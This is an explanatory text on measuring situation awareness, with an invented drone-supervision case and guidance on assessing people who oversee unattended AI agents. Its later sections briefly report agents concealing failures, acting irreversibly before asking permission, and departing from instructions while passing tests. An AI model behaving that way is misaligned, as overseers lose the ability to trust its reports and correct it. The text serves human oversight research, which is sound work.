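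*Measuring Situation Awareness* nevertheless recommends SAGAT as current best practice, provided assessors follow the published procedure, document any changes, and publish their probes so others can judge them. But one of the reviews found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance in sport, perhaps because strength and speed matter so much there.

### What a weak correlation could mean

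People who hold the state account can say that performance has many causes besides SA. Visser and Whitney (2019) state in *Are we there yet?* that good SA is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. This is compatible with a weak correlation between the two. For example, the dispatcher might know about 95 of 100 bridge closures and redirect the van in time in 55 of those 95 cases, but never redirect it in the five cases she doesn't know about. Knowing is necessary for success here, yet the correlation between them is only 0.25, because she nearly always knows and often fails for some other reason.

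Researchers can explain away any result by saying that performance has other causes. But the claim that SA is necessary for good performance can be tested. If it is true, operators who lack a crucial piece of knowledge should almost never do well, except by luck or because someone else steps in. Researchers can test this by counting how often operators who lack such knowledge still do well, but not by correlating SA scores with performance.

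On the relational account, SA includes acting on what the task demands, so a weak correlation with performance suggests that the probes measured the wrong thing. The SPAM result supports this a little, as do some eye-tracking studies in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, in which gaze was unrelated to direct measures of SA but predicted performance ratings better than those measures did. But a relational measure can also correlate highly with performance because it counts part of the performance as SA, which partly explains the correlation of 0.78 in the dial experiment.

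Supporters of the system account would not expect an individual's score to predict performance well, because a colleague or a display may hold information that the individual lacks. Mansikka and colleagues' strong result for whole groups is encouraging for them, although the researchers scored only what the pilots knew. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools that measure the SA of a whole system, so there is hardly any evidence on whether such a measure would predict performance better.

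Bakdash and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that major theories of SA may need revision and that improving people's SA may not meaningfully improve their performance. The evidence supports the second conclusion more directly than the first. A vendor who shows that a new display raises SAGAT scores has not shown that dispatchers will deliver more blood on time, and should have to measure that too. Most of the evidence uses scores averaged over many facts, which makes it a poor test of the theories' claim that it matters whether an operator knows a particular fact when she needs it.

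### Checks on an assessor's own data

Before looking at the results, the assessor should write down which probes are expected to predict which outcomes, including at least one probe and outcome that should be unrelated. For example, knowing how much fuel the vans have should not predict prompt rerouting. If it predicts rerouting as well as knowing about closed bridges does, both scores probably reflect general ability or effort.

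To estimate reliability, the assessor can score each operator's odd-numbered and even-numbered freezes separately and correlate the two halves across operators. If the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of the full score is about 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.4 gives a reliability of 0.57. Performance scores need the same check, since a few lucky deliveries can hide a real link between awareness and performance.

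The sample size is the number of operators, however many answers each one gives. Bakdash and colleagues found a paper that reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant (*p* < 0.02) by treating 54 observations from ten people as if from 54 people. With ten independent observations, *p* would be about 0.37. Even with 20 operators, an observed correlation of 0.26 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.21 to 0.63. An assessor would need about 114 operators for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. Few employers have that many dispatchers, so a local study that finds no significant link is usually weak evidence that no link exists.

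A scatter plot of SA scores against performance will show whether the relationship is curved, and whether many operators have perfect scores, in which case the probes cannot tell them apart. If the assessor then adds SA to a model that predicts performance from ability and experience, the predictions should also improve for operators whose data were not used to fit the model, because every extra predictor improves the fit a little by chance.

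An assessor judging a single dispatcher learns more from comparing her own trials than from comparing different people. Suppose she reroutes the van in time in 9 of the 12 events she knew about and in 1 of the 6 she did not know about. If awareness made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Her general ability cannot explain the gap, but the events she missed may also have been harder to deal with. To rule that out, the assessor can again tell her about some events directly, but choose those events at random and check whether she does better in them than in the rest.

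## Assessing an operator who supervises an AI system: a worked case

Employers in the European Union will soon have a legal reason to check whether the people who supervise their AI systems can do the job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, October 2026). Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules with an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

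Under the amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers to do five things. An assessor could collect evidence on each of them:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Evidence an assessor could collect |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Probes about the AI, and staged AI errors |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Confidence compared with accuracy, and how often the operator accepts wrong output |
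| Interpret its output correctly | Comprehension probes |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Staged errors that the operator has the authority to correct |
| Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt | A timed stop, after the assessor has told the operator about the fault |

Article 14 sets no pass mark for any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective as an open problem, and compliance tests as likely to be complex. Official standards might eventually help, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. The companies that build and deploy the system have a duty to enable oversight, so an operator's low score may be evidence of a fault in the display rather than the operator.

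Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that current AI agents allow effective oversight. They argue that agents produce more material than anyone can review, so users get into the habit of approving whatever the agent asks. Users also get less practice at the work itself and become worse at judging it. If developers then train agents on those approvals, they may reward output that is easy to approve instead of correct output.

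Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and report no new experiments. They cite good evidence that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Their evidence that supervising AI agents reduces people's skills over months is weaker, and includes developers' own accounts and a study of people writing essays with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at catching an agent's mistakes, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. An assessor can check for decline by repeating the assessment after the operator has spent some months on the job.

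### People watching for hazards around a drone

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* studied 18 postgraduates and research staff doing a job similar to the one in the worked case. They monitored a simulated self-driving ground vehicle or drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on it at 15 metres per second. Participants could follow them on camera views, through a vest that vibrated to show their direction, or both. They then reported how many were coming, from where and in what order, and filled in SART and a workload questionnaire.

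Participants rated their SA lower, and their workload higher, with the drone than with the ground vehicle. This was to be expected, because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, but from only eight positions around the ground vehicle. The effect of the vest is harder to interpret. With the drone, the average SART score was 16.0 with the cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest alone, even though the screens were off in the vest-alone condition and participants could see nothing.

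Based on the average ratings for each part of SART, lower demand contributed 3.3 of those 5.5 points, better understanding 2.0 and greater supply of attention 0.3. The improvement in understanding from the vest alone was not statistically significant across the two vehicles, though the improvement from the vest and cameras together was. The researchers collected spoken reports that they could have scored against the simulator's record, but they reported results only for the ratings. The vest may have helped people know more, or it may just have made the task feel easier. It also signalled every approaching hazard, whereas a real system can signal only the hazards it has detected.

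### An invented case: six drones and two displays

A better assessment of such operators would combine several measures. *FleetScape* (2026), for example, used SAGAT freezes, SART and performance tracking with experienced pilots who supervised fleets of drones. The following case and all its numbers are invented to show what an assessor can do when measures disagree.

Suppose one operator at a rescue service supervises six AI-steered drones that survey flooded villages. Part of the airspace is sometimes closed at short notice for rescue helicopters. The AI should then plan around the closure, and if it doesn't, the operator has to redirect any affected drone before it enters the closed area. The service is choosing between two displays. Display A shows raw data, such as each drone's position, height and battery level, along with a map of closed airspace. Display B shows all of this in a smaller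 window, next to an always-visible panel with the AI's plan for each drone and its confidence in that plan.

Twenty-four trained operators use both displays in a simulator over two days, and half of them start with A. With each display, every operator completes four sessions, whose order varies:

- **Freeze probes:** The assessor runs three SAGAT freezes, with six questions in each.
- **Real-time probes:** The assessor asks questions during the flight, as in SPAM.
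- **AI error:** The AI plans a route through closed airspace.
- **Display failure:** The main screen goes blank, and the AI then makes the same kind of error. A backup tablet shows where the drones are, but not the closures or the AI's plans.

| Measure | Display A | Display B | B minus A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-probe accuracy | 76% | 64% | −12 points (−20 to −4) |
| Real-time probe accuracy | 81% | 90% | +9 points (+3 to +15) |
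| Real-time response time | 6.1 seconds | 3.8 seconds | −2.3 seconds (−3.4 to −1.2) |
| AI errors caught | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 | +25 points (0 to +46) |
| AI errors caught after the display fails | 12 of 24 | 7 of 24 | −21 points (−42 to +3) |

The sessions also include closures that are harmless because no drone is approaching them. Operators redirect drones unnecessarily about equally often with both displays, so the extra errors caught with B do not come from a general readiness to intervene.

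Because the same people used both displays, the assessor has to compare each operator's two results. With the screens working, 11 operators caught the error with both displays, three missed it with both, eight caught it only with B and two only with A. Only the ten operators whose results differed between displays provide evidence that one display is better. If the displays were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time. After the display failure, seven operators caught the error only with A and two only with B. A split at least that uneven would occur 18 per cent of the time if the displays were equally good, so neither result is conclusive.

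The assessor has stronger evidence that display B's advantage depends on the screen working. When the screen fails, the number of errors caught drops from 19 to 7 with B, but only from 13 to 12 with A. The drop is 46 percentage points larger with B, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 10 to 75 points if the results of the two tests are unrelated.

### Three verdicts on the same results

On the state account, A is better for SA, because operators who used it knew more when they could not look anything up. The difference was in their knowledge of the drones and the airspace, which two-thirds of the freeze-probe questions covered. Operators got 80 per cent of these right with A and 62 per cent with B. On the remaining questions, which were about the AI, they got 68 per cent right with both displays. The panel therefore did not help operators remember the AI's plans, and it may have drawn their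 attention away from the drones. Operators caught more errors with B, but this does not change the verdict, because SA and performance are separate on the state account. An assessor would say that operators caught more because the panel made the errors easier to spot.

On the relational account, B is better as long as the screen works, because operators found information faster with it and were more likely to act before a drone reached closed airspace. Under Chiappe and colleagues' situated approach, quick answers from the panel would also count as SA. But Smith and Hancock expect a competent operator to cope with unfamiliar situations, and a blank screen is one. By that standard, operators using B had adapted more to the panel than to the traffic.

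An assessor who holds the system account would trace how information reaches the operator instead of choosing between operators' scores. With B, the panel shows the AI's plan, and the operator compares it with the closures on the map. When the screen goes blank, the operator loses both, except for what they remember. The fault is that they have no other source. The low freeze-probe score is not a fault in itself, since the panel normally supplies what the operator needs. The obvious repair is to show closures and the latest plans on the backup tablet, which would probably help with either display.

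### Which difference matters for the decision

Without the display-failure test, the service might dismiss the freeze probes as a memory test because B did better on everything else, or it might choose A because SAGAT is the best-supported measure of SA. The failure test shows that while the screen works, operators can do without much of the knowledge the freeze probes measured, but they need it to catch the error once the screen goes blank.

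The choice therefore depends on how often the AI makes errors during a display failure and how much harm those errors do. If 2 per cent of its errors happen during display failures, operators would catch about 541 of every 1,000 errors with A and 782 with B. B would then be the better choice unless a missed error during a display failure did more than about 59 times as much harm as a missed error at any other time.

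That threshold would be much lower if the same fault caused both problems. A lost data link, for example, could blank the operator's screen and leave the AI with an out-of-date list of closures. If 30 per cent of the AI's errors happened during display failures, A would be the better choice once a miss during a failure did about three times as much harm as other misses. The service can estimate these figures from its maintenance records and by testing how the AI behaves when the link fails, but not by adding more probes.

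The catch rates behind these calculations are uncertain too, so a cautious report might conclude:

> Operators caught 19 of 24 planted AI errors with display B and 13 of 24 with display A (difference 25 percentage points, 95 per cent interval 0 to 46). After the main screen failed, they caught 7 of 24 with B and 12 of 24 with A (difference 21 points in favour of A, interval from 42 in favour of A to 3 in favour of B). They also remembered less about the drones and airspace when using B. B is probably the better display while it works, but operators who have been using it will probably catch fewer errors when it fails. The service should first check whether one fault can disable both the display and the AI's access to closures. It should then add closures and the latest plans to the backup tablet, repeat the failure test, and introduce B if operators catch at least as many errors as they did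 with A. Every planted error in this two-day simulator study was visible in the AI's plan, so the study does not show whether operators using B would notice a problem that the panel leaves out. It also cannot show whether their skills would decline after months of using the panel.

The warning about problems that the panel leaves out has some experimental support. In Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear control room experiments, operators with separate displays about an agent-like system became worse at detecting problems in the plant. The assessor could test for this effect by giving one drone a failing motor while the AI's plan for it remains sensible.

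The report is weak evidence of whether any particular operator is fit to supervise the drones. An operator who missed the error with B had only one chance to catch it while the screen was working, and estimating how often that operator misses errors would take many more events. The assessor can still report specific gaps, such as a belief that the AI always knows about closures, then correct that belief and test the operator again with new events.

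### Software agents that work for hours unattended

Assessors can freeze the drone simulation because someone is supposed to be watching the drones. But a software agent may work for six hours while the person responsible for it is in meetings or asleep. If an assessor phones that person in the third hour to ask which file the agent is editing, a wrong answer is no evidence of how well they are supervising it, because they didn't need to know.

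Even people who are at their desks rarely watch agents work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who mostly set limits and agreed a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result. Many treated the agreed plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that its code was correct. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks, so they are weak evidence of how people handle a six-hour run. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) found a similar tendency to check the result instead of the work. Its participants looked at the running app in 83 per cent of their exchanges with an agent, compared with 47 per cent with non-agent AI. They also checked the code less often when they used an agent.

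The assessor can probe the operator when there is a decision to make, instead of at random freezes. Suppose a hospital analyst asks an agent to find out how many patients return within 30 days of going home. The agent works overnight on 9,000 records. It leaves out 1,200 with no age recorded and reports that 11 per cent of patients return.

| Moment | What the analyst needs to know | Example of a probe |
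|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | What it may do, and what the instructions leave open | "What will it do with incomplete records?" |
| When it asks for permission | What the action will change, and whether anyone can undo it | "Could you restore the original file after this step?" |
| When it returns the work | What it decided, and how that affects the result | "How many records did it leave out?" |
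| After an error comes to light | What depends on the faulty work | "Which reports have used the 11 per cent figure?" |

When the agent returns its work, the assessor can run something close to SAGAT. The analyst reviews the work as usual, and just before she approves it, the assessor hides it and asks the questions. The assessor can then bring the work back, ask about other facts and time the answers, as in SPAM. The assessor can also save the files and logs and give other analysts exactly the same work, which is easier with software than with traffic. The answer key should come from those files and logs rather than the agent's summary, which can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures.

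A good projection question would be, "What would the return rate be if the agent had included the missing records?" If 300 of those 1,200 patients returned, the rate would rise from 11 to about 13 per cent, and the assessor can check the answer by rerunning the analysis. An analyst who cannot give the exact figure might still know that patients with no recorded age tend to be emergency patients, who return more often.

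The choice of questions matters as much here as it does with displays. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who had built a small web game with a coding agent or with a chatbot. Those who had used the agent did worse on questions about names in the code, which snippets the code contained, and what a function was for. The groups did not clearly differ on a fourth type of question, about how a change to the code would affect the website, though those questions may have been too easy. Someone who has to repair the code needs the first three kinds of knowledge, but someone who only has to decide whether to release the website may need the fourth much more.

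Before scoring an operator's response to a permission request, the assessor should also check that the operator had time to prevent the action. If the agent deleted the original records before asking, even an operator with perfect awareness could not have saved them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has notified the operator but not given them control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against agents that act very fast or take irreversible steps.

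### Choosing which errors to plant

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for AI monitors that look for agents' decisions that a user should check. They did not test people, but their three kinds of decision are also good material for planted events:

- **A gap in the instructions.** Nobody told the hospital's agent what to do with records that have no age, so it left them out.
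- **A departure from the instructions that passes the tests.** The analyst asked for returns within 30 days, but the agent counted 28.
- **A choice that users are likely to object to.** The agent deletes its working files, which the analyst needs for an audit.

Sun and colleagues also describe how to create departures that existing tests miss. They change the program so that it still passes those tests, then write a new test that the original passes and the changed version fails. The new test establishes the ground truth because it proves that the changed program behaves differently in a way the instructions rule out. The assessor needs harmless look-alikes here too, such as unusual code that gives the right answer.

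Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors of this kind in an experiment with 36 people who knew Python. Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests missed. Participants knew those tests covered only basic functions. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero.

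Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| Stage | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
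| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.)

These stages are more useful to an assessor than a single score. An assessor who counted only whether people ran extra checks would have given nearly everyone a good score. But in 25 of the 65 cases with extra checks, participants checked nothing specific to the task. Often they just reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. They probably needed to learn where such code tends to go wrong. In five other cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not understand it, which is a failure of comprehension.

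The accounts of SA emphasize different stages. The state account focuses mainly on whether the participant understood that the code ignored refunds. On the relational account, running the right test already shows some SA, because it reflects a good sense of where the risk lies. Under the system account, the assessor would also examine why neither the tests nor the agent's messages showed the participant that refunds were ignored. If the agent in the hospital example recorded its decision to leave out 1,200 records only on one line of a very long log, knowledge of that decision was part of what Pew called ideal SA but was hardly obtainable.

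The timing of a planted error also affects how many people catch it. Dissanayake and colleagues sometimes gave participants a defect that made the tests fail. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, an assessor should plant most errors after a series of successful runs, since that is when operators normally review an agent's work.

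The choice of defect can matter even more. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the hidden defects in the billing task, but only 8 per cent of those in another task. A pass mark of, say, 60 per cent is meaningless unless the assessor has first tested the defects on other people to find out how hard they are. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish participants who fixed the defect from those who did not. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this does not prove that slower reviewers notice more.

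Employers could also plant errors in real work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and track how long people spend on reviews and how often they disagree with the agent. Shorter reviews and fewer rejections could mean that the operator has stopped paying attention or that the agent has improved. Planted errors help distinguish between the two, because an attentive operator should still catch them. However, an operator who catches 9 out of 12 over three months could have a true catch rate from about 47 to 91 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of their oversight. The employer must also ensure that every planted error is removed before it can affect a patient or customer.
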